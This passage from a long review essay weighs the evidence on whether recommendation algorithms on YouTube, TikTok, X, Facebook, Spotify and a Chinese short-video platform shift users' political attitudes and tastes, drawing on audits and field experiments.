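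When participants watched an extremist video on YouTube, 41% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist videos. Such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary videos. This fits the demand-side view, but the recommendations could also lead a viewer who reached an extremist video by another route to keep watching more of them.

### Low average exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues extend the argument from YouTube to social media in general in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). They think public debate exaggerates how much false and extremist content people see, largely because people quote totals without comparing them with everything else users see. For example, posts by Russian trolls may have reached 126 million Americans on Facebook before the 2016 election, but they made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their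 news feeds. In another study they cite, untrustworthy websites accounted for 5.9% of visits to news sites around the same election. David Rothschild, a Microsoft Research economist who co-wrote the review, says in Undark's *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?* (2024) that it is "very, very rare" for people to come to YouTube for baking videos and end up at Nazi websites.

Other reviews give higher figures. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) cites meta-reviews in which 8% to 10% of recommendations posed detectable risks to users. The figures are hard to compare, because people don't watch everything a platform recommends and "risks" may cover more than falsehood and extremism. The review by Budak and colleagues is also not independent of the YouTube research, since one of its authors, Brendan Nyhan, co-wrote the browsing study and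 another, Duncan Watts, co-wrote the bot study.

Even if the low figures are right, they cover only a narrow kind of content. In the study by Milli and colleagues, Twitter's engagement ranking promoted posts hostile to opposing groups, and such posts need not be false or extremist. A count of extremist videos also wouldn't show whether a feed had led a bicycle owner to watch repair videos for two hours a night.

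### Whether fixed tastes can answer a question about changing ones

A bot can record what YouTube would show a person, but it can't come to like any of it, so it would miss the changes in taste that Russell worries about. Having bots copy real people doesn't solve this problem, because those people's histories already include any changes that YouTube caused. If a recommended video interests a man in far-right politics and he then searches for more, the method counts his searches as his own preference. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more partisan material than bots that followed recommendations from the same starting point. The researchers conclude that the burst signalled a change in what the person wanted. That may be right, but one of the videos in the burst could have caused the change.

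Supporters of the demand-side view have some evidence about change over time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point to studies that followed viewers for many months and found that, on average, radical viewing did not increase over that time or during long sessions. If YouTube regularly strengthened a taste for radical videos, such viewing should have risen. Viewers of these videos also tended to visit other sites with similar content. Budak and colleagues cite Parler, a right-wing social network that went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Its users moved to similar sites, and total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably fall. Their demand for it evidently did not depend on one platform, although platforms may have helped to create it.

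An average can hide a feed's strong effect on a small group. If 990 people out of 1,000 watch one minute less extremist video a week because of recommendations and the other ten watch an hour more, the average falls by about 0.4 minutes. Budak and colleagues accept this point and want platforms to report exposure among the heaviest viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues deliberately included many heavy viewers, but chose them because they already watched far-right content. The critics worry mainly about people who start out moderate. If one centrist viewer in a thousand became an extremist, a random sample of 32 centrists would have only about a 3% chance of including one.

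Earlier recommendations could also have produced people's present tastes. The survey measured resentment in 2018, so videos watched in 2020 could not have caused it, though videos watched in 2015 could have. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and said that people then spent half as much time watching borderline content through them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the people most easily drawn in may already have subscribed by then, so their study would not record them as new cases. The best evidence against this explanation comes from some of the long-term viewing records, which cover 2016 to 2019, mostly before the change, and also show no average rise. But those records contain only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended.

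There is therefore good evidence that most Americans who reached extremist videos on YouTube in the early 2020s did so because of tastes they already had. The evidence that feeds do not shape tastes is much weaker.

### What recent audits of YouTube and TikTok found

Audits test platforms from outside, often with automated accounts, and those of YouTube have reached different results. Tech Policy Press' *New study suggests rightwing bias in YouTube recommendation algorithm* reports on an audit in which following recommendations led to more extreme content. Dolan (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, describes another in which recommendations pulled towards the centre, and did so faster from the extreme right than from the extreme left.

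For *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2026), Brown, Bisbee and colleagues studied 1,639 real people using their own accounts, according to the blog post *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026). Half chose videos freely, while the others followed a rule, such as always clicking on the second recommendation. The political differences between liberals and conservatives largely disappeared among those who followed a rule, which suggests that people's choices had produced most of them. Brown and colleagues found no path towards ever more extreme videos. But YouTube's recommendations became narrower the longer people followed them, and moved everyone towards moderately conservative content. User demand alone does not explain this shift, because liberals had not asked for such content. The data come from late 2020.

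Recommendations for short videos may work differently. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) started from political videos about Taiwan's election and the South China Sea, and the recommendations moved almost immediately to entertainment and other unrelated subjects.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent evidence about TikTok. In September 2025 the researchers set up 32 accounts, eight for each of four topics, and had each one search for and watch 25 videos on its topic. For the next 15 days, the accounts spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's main feed. They watched, liked and bookmarked every video that matched their topic and their side of it, along with any cooking videos, and skipped the rest.

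Political videos soon made up 60% to 80% of the feeds of accounts interested in American politics. These accounts received 5,117 such videos, which mostly agreed with the account's side. The flat-earth accounts received 735 videos on their topic, the vaccine accounts 126 and the climate accounts only six, and cooking videos eventually took over the climate accounts' feeds. A system that only followed tastes would not treat four interests so differently. Pecher and colleagues consider whether popularity explains the differences, but hashtags about vaccines were about as popular as those about American politics. TikTok may therefore suppress subjects that attract misinformation, though the audit cannot confirm this.

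In January 2026, the same researchers ran four accounts that liked political videos from both sides. The accounts received mostly left-leaning videos, and slightly more of them over time. But according to Pecher and colleagues, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) found a lean to the right, even for accounts trained on left-leaning videos. News events could explain part of the difference, because they affect which videos people make and watch.

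### How long an audit stays true

Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated earlier audits in January and February 2025 and often got different results. An audit more than three years older had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but in the new tests, watching a video for longer had the strongest effect. The researchers also requested TikTok's data on their bots and found that the platform may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows. An audit can therefore miss an effect that real users experience. Small design choices can also change the results. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that only watched partisan videos did not get a noticeably political feed.

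Evidence on X (formerly Twitter) goes out of date even faster. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) supports the demand-side view, since Twitter's ranking affected what people saw much less than their choice of accounts to follow did. But it describes the 2022 midterm elections, just before Elon Musk's changes to the platform. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites later audits in which X amplified political, toxic and unreliable posts.

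Reading the code does not fully answer the question either. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined a 2025 update that brought X's language model, Grok, into moderation, labelling and ranking. They found 13 places where the code relied on models, services, lists or settings that X had not published, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X has since published newer code, which may have closed some of these gaps and opened others.

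Instagram is the least studied of the four. Mosnar and colleagues reported in 2025 that there were no audits of it. Older research on Meta's platforms may also be out of date, because Meta stopped demoting political content in early 2025 (*AutoLike*, 2025).

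## What experiments on live feeds show about political attitudes

Automated accounts have no political opinions to change, so researchers have also altered real people's feeds, or built a realistic copy of a platform, and then asked participants about politics. The results look contradictory. Three months without Facebook's ranking did not measurably change people's politics, but a week of moving certain posts up or down in X feeds changed how participants felt about the other party.

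Most of these experiments measure affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. They usually use a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each side from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). A Democrat who rates Democrats 80 and Republicans 25 has a gap of 55. Researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people to about 54th place.

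### Removing Facebook's ranking in 2020

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on several experiments. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, from 24 September to 23 December. The rest kept the usual ranking. One hypothesis, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, was that the chronological feed would reduce polarisation.

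Facebook and Instagram users who were switched to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. The switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea by keeping Facebook's ranking but showing people less from sources that shared their politics. Such sources supplied most of what American adults saw on Facebook, so there was room for a large reduction. The change had no measurable effect on political beliefs or attitudes, according to Dartmouth's *Researchers Examine ‘Like-Minded Sources’ on Social Media* (2023). A third experiment reduced the number of reshared posts and also left attitudes unchanged, according to the Niskanen Center's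 *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

These results carry weight because they come from real people using their own accounts during a real campaign, but they are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, a chronological feed changes several things at once. More untrustworthy political content might harden someone's views while less incivility softens them, leaving a total effect near zero. Second, political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw from like-minded sources, so much of what Nyhan and colleagues removed was probably harmless, such as family photographs.

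### The dispute over Facebook's emergency changes

The comparison group may also have seen an unusual version of Facebook. In a letter to *Science* titled *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking during the experiment. To limit false claims of voter fraud after the election on 3 November, the company made news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. If they took effect just after the election, then for about 50 of the study's 90 days the chronological feed was being compared with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual.

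Bagchi and colleagues used another Meta dataset to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the months after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered that number by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary ranking would have shown about 78. The ranked feed would still have had 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, about half the reported difference.

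This calculation is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency changes did not cover the whole study. Bagchi and colleagues also think a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop.

The objection weakens the finding about content more than the finding about attitudes. If Facebook's ordinary ranking polarises people and the emergency version did so less, the experiment would have underestimated the effect of removing the ordinary ranking. Bagchi and colleagues give no direct evidence of this. They show that people normally saw worse content than under the emergency version, but the experiments on Facebook do not establish whether worse content changes anyone's politics.

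Courthouse News reports that the original researchers published a reply alongside the letter. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. *Science* decided that the paper did not need a correction, according to a press report in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. The company and its research partners both say it had no control over the paper's conclusions. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

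Preregistration committed Guess and colleagues to a plan but placed no obligations on Meta. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its algorithm to look better if it knew researchers were studying it, though they do not claim that Meta did so.

### Filter bubbles on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, avoided the problem of a changing platform by building their own. Nearly 9,000 people took part in four experiments on an interface that imitated YouTube. The researchers set the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", which keep a viewer to one side of an issue, and "rabbit holes", which lead towards more extreme videos. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising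 effect on viewers' attitudes.

Participants in the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* watched for only 23 minutes on average, so the results have little bearing on Stuart Russell's argument that a feed changes its users gradually over many visits. They do count against the fear that one evening of bad recommendations could radicalise an ordinary viewer.

Epstein and Flores found large shifts in even less time with their own imitation of YouTube, but they asked about unfamiliar foreign candidates. Liu and colleagues studied policy views, which many people had probably formed long before. Familiarity seemed to make a similar difference in the search experiments.

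### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only the position of posts they expected to be polarising, whereas a chronological feed removes the whole ranking. They described the experiment in 2024 in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and published it in Science in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

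The participants were 1,256 American users of X who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers targeted posts with at least four of these features, which made up 10.6% of an average feed before the intervention.

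After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension changed the treatment groups' feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, with 727 people, it pushed the hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unaltered. The day after the week ended, participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party.

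| Experiment | Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | Change in warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Either result alone would be weak evidence, since both intervals almost reach zero, but together they are more convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Short surveys inside the feed showed the same pattern, with a rise of 3.24 degrees (1.21 to 5.27) when hostile posts moved down and a fall of 2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) when there were more of them.

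Oddly, adding 23% more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91% of them. The added posts may have been unusually powerful because they took the reader's side. But the intervals are wide enough that one true effect could be several times the other, so the table doesn't show how the effect grows with the number of posts added or removed.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it makes a change of two degrees on a 100-degree scale sound like a historic reversal, and the researchers measured that change only a day after the experiment ended. Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and sad while they were using X, but the researchers found no significant change in these emotions in the final survey.

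The experiment shows how hostile posts affect readers, but not how many of those posts are in the feed because of X's ranking. Hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a group drew more than other posts. However, the comparison by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking did promote such hostility in an earlier version of the platform.

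### Five rankings for six months

The newest large trial, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used the same technique for much longer, altering the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American desktop users from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample of 9,386 people included a control group and five groups with different rankings, three of which the researchers had chosen through a competition.

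One ranking raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. A second did the same and also lowered posts with insults or outrage. The third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans. The fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value, and the fifth added news from credible outlets with varied politics.

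Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combined the thermometer with questions about social distance. That would move a person from 50th place in a group of 100 to 51st. The result was significant at the 5% level, so its 95% interval must lie between zero and a fall of about 0.054 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees.

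The evidence for this small effect is not very strong. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests with no real effects would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one result that passed the 5% threshold. Questions inside the feeds showed no effect, even though they produced some of the clearest results for Piccardi and colleagues. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out differed from the rest. However, the researchers had decided in advance to combine the five rankings, and every ranking moved polarisation in the expected direction.

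The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports the largest reductions in polarization for the ranking that added news (0.044 SD) and the one that also placed insults and outrage lower in the feed (0.042 SD). The trial was too small to tell whether these worked better than the others. Time on X rose by about 20 seconds a day and time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, so a platform might be able to reduce polarization without people using it much less.

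Stray and colleagues call their result similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but Piccardi measured only warmth towards the opposing party. Stray measured the gap in warmth between the two parties, which can also shrink because people come to like their own side less. Six months of altered feeds did not produce a larger change than one week, so the comparison gives no sign that the effect builds up, as Stray suggests it might. A fair test would need to follow the same intervention over both periods.

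### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All these experiments changed a feed that people already used. Removing a ranked feed may not undo any effects it has had on someone who has used it for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by including people who had not been using the algorithm.

In the summer of 2023, 4,965 active American users of X completed an experiment on its feeds. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological one, and others kept the feed they already had.

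Among the 1,206 people who began with the chronological feed, the algorithm moved political opinions in a conservative direction. On an index of views about policy and current events, those assigned to the algorithmic feed ended 0.12 SD further to the right than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). They gave more priority to issues such as immigration and crime, objected more to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and held more pro-Kremlin views about the war in Ukraine. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents.

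Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who began with it, switching it off made an average difference of 0.017 SD on the same index. The reported significance level implies an interval from about −0.03 to 0.06, so a shift back towards the left as large as the original 0.12 is very unlikely. This group was three times as large as the one in which the researchers found an effect, so a shortage of participants can't explain the result.

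The four groups' answers show the pattern more directly.

| Share at the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed with algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

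After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm resembled those who had used it all along, and so did people who had switched away from it. We would expect this if the algorithm shifts opinions fairly quickly after someone starts using it and the shift then persists.

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effects persist after it is switched off because of the accounts people follow while using it. X's algorithm showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed did, and far fewer from news organisations. Some users followed conservative activists they encountered this way. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so these activists' posts would still appear after the person switched the algorithm off. The chronological feeds available to people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts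 than the feeds of people who had never switched.

The data on which accounts people followed fit this explanation but may not account for the whole effect. Only about four more people in 100 followed a conservative account, while five to eight more in 100 gave the conservative answers about Trump and Zelensky. Some people may have kept an opinion they had formed, regardless of whom they followed afterwards.

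People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from those who kept the default. They were slightly older, more educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these traits and still found a difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire to control what one sees.

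The direction of the shift is specific to X in 2023. The experiment took place more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, compared with 3% for liberal posts. An algorithm with a different lean could push people to the left, or both sides in opposite directions.

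### Why the experiments reach different results

Separating opinions about policy from feelings about parties resolves part of the disagreement. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's algorithm changed policy opinions but had almost no effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. The second result agrees with the Facebook experiments. Someone can become more worried about immigration without becoming any colder towards Democrats. Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party, but by targeting posts that attack it, and they did not test whether policy opinions also changed.

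The amount of politics in the feed probably also matters. Nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. The share was about a third in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, who had recruited people with at least some politics in their feeds. On Facebook, political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw from like-minded sources. The same ranking change would therefore alter much less political reading on Facebook than on X.

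Some of the experiments that found no effect may also have missed effects as small as the one Stray and colleagues reported. A simple comparison of two groups needs about 17,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 SD. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers can reduce that number considerably, but four experiments with fewer than 9,000 participants in total could still easily miss such an effect. The results of Liu and colleagues therefore don't necessarily contradict those of Stray and colleagues.

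Another possibility is that a ranking's effects persist after it is switched off, because users still follow the accounts they had already chosen. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this explains why Guess and colleagues saw no change when they switched off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody has tested this explanation by switching the ranking on for Facebook users who had been without it. Experiments in which people left Facebook give it some support, because they also stopped seeing posts from the accounts they followed. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, reduced reported support for Trump, although the result fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

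The Facebook and X experiments took place at different times, so the effects of platform and period cannot be separated. The Facebook experiments ran during a tense election under emergency rules. Outsiders tested X's algorithm during a quieter summer, after the company had changed owners. Both companies have since changed their feeds.

### What a trial of individuals cannot detect

In each of these experiments, the researchers changed some people's feeds and left the rest of the platform as it was. This is the right way to measure how a feed affects its reader, but it misses any effect that reaches both the people whose feeds were changed and the people they were compared with.

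A trial that gives some readers a chronological feed can miss effects of engagement ranking that reach both groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ranking rewards angry headlines, so a newspaper writes more of them and its readers' average warmth towards the other party falls from 40 degrees to 36. Reading the ranked feed lowers it by one more degree, to 35. The trial would compare 35 with 36 and find an effect of one degree. It would miss the other four degrees because both groups still read the same newspaper. If the platform dropped the ranking for everyone and the newspaper went back to its old headlines, warmth would rise by five degrees. The same problem arises when politicians write for the algorithm, or when friends pass on opinions from their own feeds.

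Stray argues in an account of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that a platform would reduce polarisation more than the trial did, because less polarised people share less polarising material and creators would adapt to the new ranking. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on phones. These are good reasons to expect a larger effect, but adaptation could also reduce it. Partisan writers might learn to phrase attacks in ways the language model doesn't detect, and readers who miss the old posts might look for them elsewhere.

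Smaller experiments can reproduce some of this feedback by letting participants' choices change the ranking that others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports one such experiment. A ranking that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement produced more polarised audiences and more reading of extreme content than a neutral one. Although this result concerns what people read rather than what they came to believe, it shows that a ranking and its users can reinforce each other, an effect that a trial with a fixed ranking would miss.

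A platform could measure effects among friends by randomising whole communities, so that people who know each other get the same kind of feed. This design would miss how a national newspaper or a presidential candidate responds to the feed, because they write for all the communities at once. To measure those responses, researchers would have to compare countries or periods, which also differ in many other ways.

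### The experiments side by side

The table gives the main result of each experiment. A minus sign means less warmth in the rows for Piccardi and colleagues and less polarisation in the row for Stray and colleagues.

| Study | Platform and participants | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on attitudes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological order | 3 months | None detected |
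| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer like-minded sources | Election period | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, nearly 9,000 people | More partisan recommendations | 23 minutes on average | No polarising effect detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 727 people, 2024 | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | +2.11 degrees towards the other party (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 529 people, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 7 days | −2.48 degrees towards the other party (−4.79 to −0.17) |
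| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 1,206 people, 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative (0.04 to 0.21), no change in polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 3,759 people, 2023 | Algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | 0.02 SD (about −0.03 to 0.06), no change in polarisation |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit, 9,386 people, 2024–25 | Five new rankings | 6 months | −0.027 SD in polarisation (between 0 and about −0.054) |

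The most useful next experiment would repeat the design of Gauthier and colleagues on Facebook or Instagram, switching ranking on for some people and off for others while recording whom they follow. If opinions changed only among people whose ranking was switched on, the lasting effects of earlier ranking would be a good explanation for the null results of 2020. If opinions changed in neither group, the results would more likely differ because of the platforms, especially how much politics each one shows.

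Researchers could test the account-following explanation more directly by having some participants return to the accounts they followed before the experiment. If their opinions then moved back, the accounts were maintaining the shift; otherwise, the shift had persisted without the posts that produced it. In either experiment, researchers would need to ask about both policy and the other party, continue the surveys for months after the feeds returned to normal, and get a dated record of every change the company made to its ranking in the meantime.

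## Whether feeds change interests and values

The experiments on live feeds asked people about their politics directly. Research on tastes relies more on records of what people clicked on or watched, which are harder to interpret. The viewing record of the man whose feed filled with chess videos could look the same whether his interest had grown or the system had detected an old one. The feed may also just be showing more videos on one subject and fewer on everything else. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds another possibility, that a system which keeps retraining on its users' behaviour has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

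### Why click logs cannot settle the question

A viewing log can mix together changes in a person's tastes, in the system's data about those tastes and in the videos on offer. Suppose a log contains these figures for a woman who watches gardening videos.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening videos shown, out of 100 videos | 15 | 60 |
| Gardening videos watched | 6 | 36 |
| Share of gardening videos watched | 40% | 60% |

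She watches 30 more gardening videos in June, mostly because the feed offers her more of them. If she had kept watching 40% of those offered, she would still have watched 24, which is 18 more than before.

The other 12 come from the rise from 40% to 60%. She may have grown keener on gardening, or the system may have learned which gardening videos she likes. Suppose she has always watched 80% of the vegetable videos she is shown and 20% of the lawn videos. In January, the system showed her five about vegetables and ten about lawns, so she watched 4 + 2 = 6. By June, it had learned to show her 40 about vegetables and 20 about lawns, so she watched 32 + 4 = 36. The log is the same as it would be if she had grown keener, even though her tastes have not changed.

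A log that labelled vegetables and lawns separately would resolve this case, but the same ambiguity would arise within the vegetable category. If she started watching more vegetable videos, she might have become more interested in vegetables, or the system might have started showing her more videos about tomatoes, which she already grew.

Researchers can isolate the effect of what users are shown by changing it at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment on Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, the researchers replaced some of each group's recommendations with titles from a chosen category, for example showing films instead of television series.

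This design shows how much people's viewing depends on what they are offered, but not whether their tastes have changed. To detect a change in taste, researchers would have to give both groups the same options afterwards and see whether they still chose differently. They could also look at what people seek out for themselves, for example in a search box.

### Ratings that influence other ratings

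A laboratory experiment can avoid the problem by showing everyone the same item. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reported three experiments on whether the rating a recommender system displays affects people's own ratings. In two of them, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them.

People's own ratings moved towards the displayed rating, and they moved further when the researchers shifted it further. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was. This suggests that participants treated the rating as advice, much as people seem to trust the top result of a search, and were not only anchored by the number.

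Neither a narrower menu nor a better-informed system can explain this result. But a rating given just after a programme is a very limited measure of taste. Someone who sees a high predicted rating may enjoy the programme more, or she may enjoy it no more than anyone else but rate it higher because she doubts her own judgement. The experiments don't show whether she would choose a similar programme the following week.

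The result also makes companies' own data harder to trust. If a system predicts four stars and seeing that prediction leads a viewer to give four instead of three, the company will record the prediction as accurate.

### What happens when the recommendations stop

Field trials can test whether a change in behaviour outlasts its cause. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on the service. For two weeks in April and May 2019, the app's home page offered each user ten podcasts. For one group, a model chose the podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The other group saw the most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country.

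Personalised recommendations increased the number of podcast streams per user by 29%. They also narrowed what people listened to, which Holtz and colleagues measured with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −(s₁ ln s₁ + s₂ ln s₂ + …),

where each s is the share of a person's listening that belongs to one category, such as comedy or true crime. Entropy is zero if all the listening is in one category, and rises as it spreads across more of them. Among people who streamed anything, it was 11.5% lower in the personalised group. For someone who listens to two categories, that is roughly the difference between an even split and a 70–30 split. The personalised group included many people who would otherwise not have listened at all, which could have distorted the comparison. But the estimated fall was almost the same, 11.3%, among people who would have streamed a podcast in either group.

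People in the personalised group also started about 10% more streams from other parts of the app, such as the search page and their saved library. Holtz and colleagues see this as evidence that recommendations can affect what people seek out. A simpler explanation for at least some of the increase is that people may have discovered a podcast on the home page, saved it and played the next episode from the library, which would count as a stream from elsewhere.

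During the two-and-a-half-month follow-up, the differences between the groups shrank quickly, and some disappeared. If the recommendations had given people new tastes, their listening should have stayed different. But the trial was a mild test, because Spotify hid the row of suggestions as soon as someone streamed or followed any podcast. It therefore shows that the effect of brief exposure to recommendations soon wears off, but provides little evidence about a feed that someone uses every day for years.

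Personalisation does not always narrow people's choices. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left the variety of individuals' choices unchanged or slightly increased it. They also cite earlier research on Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave the service. If variety helps keep people on a service, a company that cares about long-term use has some reason to keep its users' tastes broad, whereas Stuart Russell expects companies to profit from making them predictable.

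### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

The effects of a trial on a short-video platform lasted, unlike those of Spotify's trial. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign that one of China's largest platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 to discourage late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the recommender system raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one.

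The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the treatment group, for about two months. During the campaign, the reminders increased late-night use by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the system had been showing some people fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. Because these people rarely saw such videos, they had little chance to show their interest by watching them, so the system never corrected its mistake. The reminders gave it new information, and it went on recommending more celebrity videos after the campaign. On this account, the feed changed to match people's existing tastes.

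The comparison with Spotify supports this explanation. Spotify chose its recommendations before the trial and did not update them, and the effects faded, whereas the short-video system kept learning and the effects persisted. Something similar may have happened in the experiment on X, where people who switched the algorithm off still followed accounts they had found while using it. In both the short-video and X experiments, a temporary change could have had a lasting effect by altering what people saw later. But the Spotify podcast trial and the short-video trial differed in many other ways, including how quickly people could go through recommendations.

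The evidence also fits the possibility that tastes did change. A single clip of less than 30 seconds probably didn't give many people a new interest. But if someone watched the clip to the end, the system could have responded with dozens of other celebrity videos, and those might have created one. The feed would contain more celebrity videos whether the system had discovered an interest or produced it.

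The platform could separate these possibilities by restoring the system's pre-campaign profiles for a random half of the treated users. If those users' behaviour returned to normal, the lasting effect would have come from what the system had learned. If they kept watching more celebrity videos when offered them, or searched for more, the users themselves would probably have changed.

### What people click on and what they say they want

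A feed can serve people badly without changing their tastes if what they click on differs from what they want on reflection. Milli and colleagues tested for this gap in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users. They collected the first ten posts that each person's engagement-ranked feed would have shown and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. They then mixed the two sets and asked each person about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

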